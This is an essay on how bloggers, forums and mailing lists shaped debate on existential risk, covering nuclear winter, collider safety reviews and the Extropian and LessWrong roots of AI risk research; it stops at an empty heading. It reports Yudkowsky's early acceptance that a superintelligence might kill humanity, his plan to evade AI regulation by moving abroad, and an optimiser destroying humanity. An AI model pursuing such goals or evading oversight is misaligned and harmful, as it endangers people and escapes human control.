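# Independent writers and online communities in the public debate on existential risk

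## What existential risk is, and who writes about it outside institutions

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Commonly discussed examples include all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Some universities, governments and companies employ researchers to study these risks, but much of what the public reads or watches about them comes from people without such jobs, including bloggers, newsletter writers, forum users, video makers and readers who write letters.

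### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope, the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, whether the victims could recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and, for the people it destroys, terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. If it happened, it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second possibility includes futures in which people survive, such as one where civilisation collapses and can never rebuild.

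A global catastrophe, by contrast, does serious harm worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons. As an existential risk, he imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine to do it. Nuclear war could fall into either category. Bostrom thought an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be existential, while a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be. The COVID-19 pandemic was a global catastrophe, and mass job losses from AI would be one at worst. Neither is an existential risk in the strict sense, though outsiders have written a great deal about both.

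Bostrom also counted as existential risks dangers that later proved impossible. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but nobody was sure at the time. Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people have to make decisions based on what they know.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's threshold for existential risk unnecessarily high and objects that it puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, which answers the charge of callousness but perhaps not the worry about where attention and money will go. Still, the distinction is hard to do without when reading popular writers, who easily slide from "billions would die" to "everyone would die", a claim that needs much more evidence.

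### A matter of degree

A non-institutional writer publishes on these risks without the backing or editorial control of a university, government, company or established news outlet. This independence is a matter of degree. An unpaid hobbyist can post anything and risks only their reputation. A writer who lives on readers' subscriptions also has no editor, but must keep an audience. Someone on a grant has to satisfy a funder, usually before starting to write. An employee of a small non-profit is close to being an institutional writer, because a director and colleagues may read their drafts.

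Writers move along the scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, posted in online groups in the 1990s and later founded a small non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson founded the blog Overcoming Bias, according to Beard and Torres (2024) in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field. Hanson held a university post while writing for the blog. The scale is therefore better applied to the conditions in which a piece is published than to its writer.

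Many of the writers and much of the money come from a few overlapping movements. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Its followers found one another largely through the early internet. Bostrom's interest in existential risk grew out of transhumanism, because the technologies transhumanists hoped for were also the ones that could go most badly wrong. The rationalist community is the network of readers and writers that grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong. Effective altruism tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members concluded that most of the people they could help have not been born yet, and the movement became a large funder of work on existential risk, including work at Yudkowsky's institute.

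That money makes it harder to say who is independent. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021) lists the wealthy donors behind the academic side of the field, among them Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and a charity of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that pledged over $15 million to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Beard and Torres raise the possibility, without citing cases, that researchers may have kept criticism to themselves for fear of losing such support. A blogger on a grant from the same donors would have the same reason to keep quiet.

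### Extinction in print, 1897 to 2000

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but nearly all of them are religious. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* summarises the work of Moynihan, a historian who points out that an apocalypse has a meaning and usually an afterlife, while extinction has neither. The idea that humans might die out, as mammoths did, depended on fossil evidence and then on Darwin's work. By the end of the nineteenth century, a popular author could write about it. H. G. Wells began his essay "The Extinction of Man" (1897) by blaming human egotism for making the idea seem incredible. He also complained that if a storyteller put this "sober probability" into a tale, every reviewer in London would call the theme impossible.

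Editors were more willing to publish on the subject when the author was famous. Winston Churchill published "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine in 1924, warning that science was giving humanity the means to exterminate itself. Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme behind the atomic bomb, later took up the subject. In 1945 some of them got around the problem of access by founding their own magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Two years later they added the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. It was first set at seven minutes to midnight, then moved to two in 1953 after the first thermonuclear tests, and back to 17 in 1991 as the Cold War ended. The clock represents a group's judgement rather than a measurement, and it has probably lasted because it puts that judgement into a picture any newspaper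 can print.

Environmental warnings reached the public through trade books. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had left a government job to write, argued against indiscriminate pesticide use in *Silent Spring* (1962) and called environmental contamination the central problem of the age, alongside extinction by nuclear war. Paul and Anne Ehrlich, biologists by training, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) on commission and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death. Famine did not come on the scale and timetable they described. Isaac Asimov, a biochemistry professor better known for science fiction, wrote *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), which Beard and Torres consider the first non-fiction book on the whole range of possible existential catastrophes. Jonathan Schell's "The Fate of the Earth" ran in The New Yorker in 1982. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy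 argued in the Wired article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that people should give up some lines of research because the technologies they lead to are too dangerous.

Everyone on this list had an editor, and nearly everyone was already well known or held a position. An unknown reader with a good argument had little beyond the letters page. It is less clear what the editors checked. They let the Ehrlichs' forecast through. Between the wars, as Harper shows, respectable British publishers also put out a stream of books that tied the survival of the species to eugenics, and one writer wished for "controlled and legalized infanticide". Editors also want a good read, which contributes to what Bostrom calls "good-story bias", where catastrophes that make gripping stories come to seem likelier than dull ones.

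### Sagan and nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that nuclear war might end the human species by changing the weather. Sagan was an established figure, a Cornell professor and the presenter of the television series *Cosmos*, but he took this new scientific result to the public almost two months before the paper behind it appeared in *Science* on 23 December.

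The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. In 1971 a spacecraft found the planet covered by a dust storm, with the upper air warmer than usual and the ground much colder because the dust was absorbing sunlight. Sagan and several colleagues later asked whether a nuclear war could do the same to the Earth. Burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot, which would rise high into the atmosphere, spread, and leave the surface dark and cold. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, sunlight at the ground fell to a few percent of normal, and inland temperatures dropped to minus 25 degrees Celsius and stayed below freezing for months. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, added that 100 megatons exploded over cities might be almost as bad. Richard Turco, a member of the team, coined the term.

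Sagan played a small part in the calculations. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* explains that the group needed his fame partly because three of its members worked at a NASA centre whose director dreaded offending the Reagan administration. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes a professional publicity campaign, with a public-relations firm, a Washington conference on Halloween with 500 participants and a satellite link to Soviet scientists, and a box in the Parade article that urged readers to write to Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine, dates the hiring of the firm to April 1983, half a year before the public heard anything.

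Scientists had reviewed the work at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April, and the team had submitted it to Science. The bigger problem was how Sagan described the result. He told Parade's readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised it and that there seemed to be agreement on the overall conclusion. He wrote of "a real possibility" of human extinction, where the wording in Science was that the possibility "cannot be excluded". He conceded that the effects might prove more modest, but argued that scientific caution is out of place with billions of lives at stake. Those stakes are a good reason to act on an uncertain finding, but a poor reason to make it sound more certain than it is.

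More than 10 million Americans received that issue of Parade, and Sagan's warning also drew the attention of world leaders. He debated nuclear winter before Congress in 1984, and Pope John Paul II invited him to discuss it. Congress ordered the Pentagon to study the question, and by early 1985 Reagan was mentioning nuclear winter. In 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) write in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* that American government scientists responsible for understanding the effects of nuclear weapons had been unaware of the phenomenon, and they give its discoverers "great credit".

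Further effects are harder to find. Scouras and colleagues see little or no change in American nuclear strategy. Powell found that the public's expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, before Sagan's *Parade* article. The polls are an imperfect test of the article's influence because Sagan's point was how bad a war would be, not how likely. Some 100 million people also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, three weeks after the article appeared, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

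The criticism was partly personal and partly political. Edward Teller, the weapons physicist, called Sagan a "propagandizer". The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study* describes a House hearing in March 1985 at which Sagan said he would give the Pentagon's study a D. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that he had heard no science from Sagan, only "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement". Other modellers raised a more serious objection. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using better climate models, were getting something closer to a "nuclear fall", still severe enough to ruin harvests, and Thompson saw no real possibility of extinction. In Bostrom's terms, they had moved nuclear winter from an existential risk towards a global catastrophe. But many people concluded that the whole worry had been exaggerated,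 the physicist Frank von Hippel recalled to Retro Report, a maker of historical documentaries.

Forty years later, the science is still unsettled. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists major uncertainties at every step from the detonations to the effects on society. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, and also to the mixing of science with politics. Sagan's side was not the only one to mix them. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that university scientists have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. The laboratories also had budgets at stake. Institutions give researchers colleagues and computers, but they sometimes also give them an interest in the answer.

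### Publishing without an editor

Sagan published in Parade before the journal paper appeared, but he still needed the approval of the magazine's editors, and the paper followed within weeks, giving rivals a chance to challenge it. The internet let people whom no magazine would have printed reach readers directly, without anyone's approval and without whatever checking editors and publishers had done before publication.

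Writing on nuclear winter shows how checking changes outside institutions. Energyskeptic's blog post *Environmental effects of nuclear winter* condenses the National Academies' study to the parts its writer found interesting. The post notes that the Academies did not estimate deaths, then gives a range of one to five billion from other researchers. The writer is open about this, but a hurried reader could easily think the figure came from the Academies, and there was no editor to move it. Schiff's self-published newsletter series, *Nuclear Winter Update*, cites modelling papers and satellite studies, so a patient reader can check its claims, though only after publication.

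Bostrom posted his paper on existential risks to a discussion site run by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, and asked readers for comments. He also published it in a peer-reviewed journal, where other specialists check a paper before it appears. Most people who write about existential risk online get comments from readers but no peer review.

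## A reader's letter and the collider safety reviews, 1999 to 2008

In March 1999 Scientific American ran "A Little Big Bang", an article by Madhusree Mukerjee about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was nearly ready at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The collider would smash gold nuclei into each other at almost the speed of light and briefly recreate the hot soup of particles that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. Several alarmed readers wrote in, and in July the magazine printed a letter from one of them, Walter Wagner. The exchange that followed helped bring about a formal review of whether a physics experiment could destroy the Earth.

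### The letter and its writer

Wagner began with Stephen Hawking's idea that tiny black holes existed in the first moments of the universe. If a collider made one, he wrote, it might start absorbing matter before it exploded, sink to the centre of the Earth and devour the planet within minutes. His calculations suggested that RHIC was not powerful enough, but he added that "my calculations might be wrong" and asked whether the machine was definitely below the threshold. Smith's *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a post to a physics mailing list, preserves the letter and the magazine's reply.

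Descriptions of Wagner vary. Physics World called him "a trained nuclear physicist", while the physicist who answered his letter remembered him as "a banana farmer in Hawaii". The fullest account is in The Register's *Botanist sues to stop CERN hurling Earth into parallel universe* (2008). Wagner majored in biology at Berkeley with a minor in physics, spent three years at law school, worked in nuclear medicine and radiation safety, taught at a grade school and founded a botanical garden in Hawaii. A guest biography from the radio show Coast to Coast AM lists the same degree and adds early work with a cosmic-ray detector. He knew more physics than most people who write to magazines, but "nuclear physicist" overstates it. His credentials hardly mattered in 1999, because other people could answer his question without trusting him.

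### The reply and the alarm

The editors sent the letter to Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek agreed that scientists must take such possibilities seriously, and recalled the Manhattan Project's worry about igniting the atmosphere. He dismissed black holes because RHIC's collisions would come nowhere near producing strong gravity. He then raised a subject Wagner had not mentioned, writing that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would make strangelets, lumps of a new kind of matter. One might worry that a strangelet would convert the ordinary matter around it, like ice-nine in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, which freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek thought this was not plausible either.

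The most frightening idea in the affair, strangelets, therefore came from Wilczek, the expert. According to Discover's *World Science Festival*, he later told an audience that he had found his reply boring and added strangelets to spice it up.

On 18 July the Sunday Times of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". Brookhaven received calls and emails from as far away as Australia and India. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reports that the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced the next day that there was "no chance" of a disaster. Jonathan Leake, who wrote the Sunday Times article, replied that it had quoted physicists who thought the risk small, and that the laboratory had mishandled its response.

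The letters in Scientific American seem to have started Marburger's review, and the Sunday Times headline made it urgent. The laboratory's staff bulletin, in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), says Marburger read the letters and recruited a committee before the newspaper story appeared. The Sunday Times article supports this account because it mentioned the committee. Wong, in *The Safety of Strangelets*, places the headline before the review.

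Robert Jaffe of MIT chaired the committee. Its other members were Wit Busza, also of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek, who had already said in print that the danger was implausible. All four had research funding from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for RHIC. On 12 August, while the committee was still working, the department approved the start of operations, though the high-energy collisions were still months away.

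### Strangelets and the Moon

Protons and neutrons are made of particles called up quarks and down quarks. A heavier kind, the strange quark, is not found in ordinary matter. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump with roughly equal numbers of all three. Some theorists have suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei, in which case a strangelet that absorbed a nucleus would release energy and grow.

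Whether a strangelet could keep growing depends on its electric charge. Atomic nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them and collect electrons, becoming an odd but harmless atom. A negative one would pull in a nucleus, absorb it, take up electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) that they knew of no barrier to a negative strangelet's rapid growth.

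For that to happen at RHIC, strange matter would have to be stable, even in very small lumps (strangelets), a collision would have to produce one, and its most stable form would have to be negatively charged. The committee thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so one would be unlikely to form there. The committee also expected RHIC to be less likely to make strangelets than older, lower-energy machines, where none had been found.

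The committee did not want to rely on theory alone, so it also considered cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They include heavy nuclei such as iron, which have been striking iron in the Moon's surface for about five billion years. The committee estimated that there had been about 10²⁸ such collisions (a 1 followed by 28 zeros), compared with about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years at RHIC. If RHIC could be expected to make even one dangerous strangelet in that time, collisions on the Moon should already have made about 10¹⁷ of them, yet the Moon still exists.

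The comparison's weak point is speed. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products move fast and may break up before they can do harm, whereas a collider's two beams meet head-on and the products can be almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, who examined the question around the same time, assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only in gold collisions, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest between the two nuclei. On that assumption, the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety. They looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets made there would drift into newly forming stars and convert them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen.

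That second study came from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, which makes CERN's reassurance a little more credible. But CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so it was not disinterested either.

In October 1999, Jaffe's committee reported that the disaster scenarios were "firmly excluded" by evidence, theory or both, and that it saw no reason to delay the collider.

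### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, criticised how both groups had handled small probabilities but did not challenge the theoretical case. The margin of 10¹⁷ on the Moon depended on favourable assumptions. When the committee allowed for fast strangelets breaking up and required collisions at RHIC's full energy, the figure dropped to about 10,000 strangelets on the Moon for each one at RHIC. In the first version of its report, the committee said that this still left "a comfortable margin of error".

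Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that the Moon's survival is excellent evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC but poor evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is still uncomfortably high when the Earth is at stake. If RHIC were bound to make a dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would have formed on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. If the chance at RHIC were only 1 in 10,000, an average of one would have formed on the Moon, and the chance of none forming would be 1/e, or about 37%.

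Dar and his co-authors had made a similar slip. They calculated that the risk was at most 2 in 100 million over RHIC's ten-year life, and concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, long enough for a disaster to become likely if the risk were as high as their limit allowed.

Kent also complained that the physicists had never asked how small a risk had to be to be acceptable. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion. The limit of 2 in 100 million allowed an expected 120 deaths, and the most cautious limit in the committee's refined calculations still allowed 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was sure to kill 120 people. De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the numbers like this. But safety regulators already compare small chances of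 death, and Kent worked out that British rules for radioactive waste, applied consistently, would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be below 1 in 10¹⁵. He conceded that the benefits of the research might justify some risk, which is a different argument from calling the risk negligible.

These figures are upper limits and don't show that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. The committee changed its report in response to his criticism. It removed the reassuring remarks about its lunar limits, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and based its case on theory. According to Kent, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

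Kent's paper had an error of its own, which doubled the committee's worst figure. The error did not affect the argument and went unnoticed for twelve years. Kent corrected it in 2015 after a query from Eric Johnson, a law professor who had been studying the collider cases.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned the worry into a general rule. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they are giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. A reader who wants the actual probability has to allow for a mistake:

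P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is not.

In a made-up example, the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion if the argument is sound, the chance that the argument is unsound is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster in that case is 1 in 10,000. The sound case adds just under 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the unsound case adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 both for the chance that the argument is unsound and for the chance of disaster in that case, which gives a total of just over 1 in a million.

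To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. The estimate comes from biomedicine, and they allow that the rate may be lower in physics. But physicists also make mistakes when a lot depends on the answer. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The supernova argument about strangelets takes around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall.

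The safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The Earth's long history would look the same to us whether such disasters were impossible or common, so that history is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using data on when planets formed, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the limit Dar and his co-authors had given.

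That outcome supports Ord's case but also shows its limits. The safety argument failed, yet its conclusion remained true. When an argument fails, the risk depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that is for a collider. Their formula helps show that an estimate of one in a billion deserves less trust, but it is less useful for producing a new estimate.

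Ord and colleagues also considered whether the reasoning proves too much, since nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil will not end the world. But there is no known way that it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. For a collider, physicists had described possible mechanisms. Ord and colleagues suggest using several independent arguments, so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole case, and splitting the assessment between two teams that criticise each other's work. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, while the other plays devil's advocate and argues that there is a danger. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had already discussed a similar arrangement, in which the first team makes the case for safety and the second looks for flaws in it.

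### The lawsuit and CERN's report

By 2008 CERN was about to start a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and physicists were taking the possibility of black holes more seriously. In 1999 Jaffe's committee had called collisions with strong gravitational effects "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later theorists were discussing how they might study black holes at a collider, because gravity could be far stronger at tiny distances if space has extra dimensions. They expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, by a process that Hawking had predicted but no experiment had directly observed. The answer to Wagner's question about RHIC was still no, but the same question about the LHC needed a longer answer.

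On 21 March 2008, Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN. They alleged that the LHC could destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a microscopic black hole or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole). Hart (2008), in *Big Island man fearing black hole files lawsuit*, reports that they wanted to block the LHC until there was a safety report and an environmental assessment.

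The case was difficult because the LHC was not American. The United States had paid $531 million towards it, less than a tenth of the cost by the government's figures, and had no vote on CERN's council. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), dismissed the case on 26 September for lack of jurisdiction. Wilczek was among three physicists who submitted a brief. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010. Its ruling, which appears in full in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), held that "speculative fear of future harm" gave Wagner no right to sue, and that an order against the US government could not stop CERN.

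Neither court decided whether the LHC was safe. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) thought no other lawsuit was likely to reach that question. Johnson added that a judge who had to decide it would have trouble because every possible expert witness has a personal stake, either in a physics career or in not being killed by a black hole.

CERN published its own answer that summer. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth. They acknowledged that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. So they began with the theoretical reasons for expecting any black hole to decay. If those were wrong, most black holes would carry an electric charge,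 and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If some were neutral as well as stable, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have trapped them, and those stars still exist. For strangelets, they had data from RHIC, which nobody had in 1999. The particles RHIC produced fitted a simple model in which the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make a strangelet.

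Ord and colleagues praised the black-hole work for combining separate arguments, though they did not think it should be the final word. Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiment, but the reviewers were still close to the project. Four of the five worked at CERN, and a panel from the CERN Scientific Policy Committee checked their report. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* lists the panel's members, who included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Some of the confidence was also hard to justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A number that small can only be the risk assuming the argument is sound, because no human argument is that reliable.

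Wagner's letter and his lawsuit should be judged separately. In the letter, he asked a narrow question and admitted he might be wrong, and an editor passed it to someone who could check it. The answer was no, but the question was still useful because answering it properly exposed weak reasoning about risk among people who knew the physics far better than he did. In the lawsuit, he made much larger claims, which were weak and which his earlier question does not support. CERN also did not need a lawsuit to look into safety, having commissioned its first review of the LHC, published in 2003, because of questions people had asked about earlier colliders.

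## How a transhumanist mailing list led to a field of AI risk research

The people who made AI a subject of existential-risk research began by writing to one another on an email list, whereas Walter Wagner had needed a magazine to print his question and a physicist to answer it. Over the next twenty years, some of them founded institutes, won over donors or took jobs at AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, left the fullest record. As a teenager he wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, but he has spent most of his adult life warning against it.

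### The Extropians

The Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group, ran its email list through the 1990s. Extropians hoped that technology would end ageing, raise human intelligence and open up space. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable archive, lists Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky as notable members, along with Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI research.

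Many Extropians were interested in the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word for the point at which technology produces minds smarter than ours and humans can no longer predict what comes next. In September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent two weeks debating the idea with Vinge on the list. Yudkowsky, who turned 19 that month, also took part, though he would have had little chance of doing so in a journal.

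### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky announced two web pages to the list, describing them as "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". The announcement, *Sites* (1996), gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He assumed at the time that superintelligent beings would be ethical and would therefore upgrade him rather than kill him.

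Two years later he gave up the second half of that assumption. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms because it was efficient. He did not see this as a reason to slow down. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. He added that his commitment would hardly change for any probabilities between 0% and 90%. Years before he began to warn against superintelligence, he had seen that it might kill everyone and thought the deaths might be worth it.

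In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person, which would redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it was far beyond human ability. He wanted this by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, and that AI had to arrive first. He also wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, and he mentioned Australia and China as places where the project could move.

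The plan called for a non-profit organisation, which became the Singularity Institute and later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky gives the founding date as July 2000. Beard and Torres give 2005, which cannot be right because Yudkowsky last modified the page containing his note in April 2001.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in the year the institute was founded. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of a series of posts he wrote in 2008 about this period, he recalls believing that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, and that if nothing was right, nothing mattered anyway. Then it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning, and that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, probably would. He set out to design a fallback morality for the AI, expecting a small fix,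 and for the first time had to think in detail about how a programmer could write moral values into a machine. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design an AI with benevolent goals, though he still regarded this as a precaution.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the decisive step came from a science-fiction story Eliezer Yudkowsky never finished, about a device that forced a particular outcome without thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an "optimization process", something that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. An AI of this kind takes in information and uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each possible action. It scores those outcomes with a "utility function" and takes the action that leads to the highest score. Better predictions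 make the AI more effective, but they do not change what it scores highly, which could be anything.

He now concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, including "computers without programs to run", so the deaths he had been willing to accept in 1998 would have achieved nothing.

Yudkowsky dates this realisation to "late 2002" in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), while LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003. He admitted he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and a reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened a year earlier. Posts from the time are better evidence than memories from 2008, when he was also using the story to teach a lesson about rationality. In March 2003 he was writing to the Extropians about hostile AIs, and in December 2004 he told another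 list that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Both posts fit a change that began in 2000 and was complete by about the end of 2002.

Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write code, and he found it hard to say so in a field that respected people with working programs. His institute was founded to bring about the Singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from a Singularity.

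Few people publish such a detailed account of their own mistakes, and it makes his later warnings easier to take seriously. It is also a reason to be cautious about them, because he had been just as sure of the opposite view. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one reader asked how far his "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The reader added that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

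### From email to blogs

Yudkowsky had started a list of his own, SL4, in February 2000. The name stood for "shock level four", his label for people who were not disturbed by even the most extreme ideas about the future. SL4 was smaller and more tightly run than the Extropians list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and moderators discouraged members from going over the basics again.

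Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's blog with Hanson, was easier for strangers to find. In 2008 they argued there about how quickly AI would improve, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to be spread over many systems and firms that learned from and traded with one another, so that no single project would get so far ahead. The disagreement matters because a runaway AI would leave no time to correct a mistake, while gradual progress would give people a chance to notice and fix problems.

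Readers also challenged Yudkowsky in the comments. Under his post on optimisation, a commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimisation process, and that mathematical simplicity is no reason to build something. Yudkowsky agreed that people do not work like that, but kept his main idea. The criticism was quick and often expert, but nobody could make him revise a post before it appeared.

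LessWrong followed in 2009 as a forum where anyone could propose a post and readers' votes helped decide which posts others saw. According to the article *LessWrong* on a wiki critical of the site, the forum's first users came from Overcoming Bias, SL4 and the Extropians list. Yudkowsky's essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction brought in many people who had never heard of any of the three.

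One early contributor, a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. He wrote about AI as well as medicine, politics and psychology, so he reached readers who would not have visited a forum about rationality. He took the blog down in 2020 because The New York Times planned to publish his full name, then returned the next year with a newsletter, Astral Codex Ten.

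### One idea, from the lists to the laboratories

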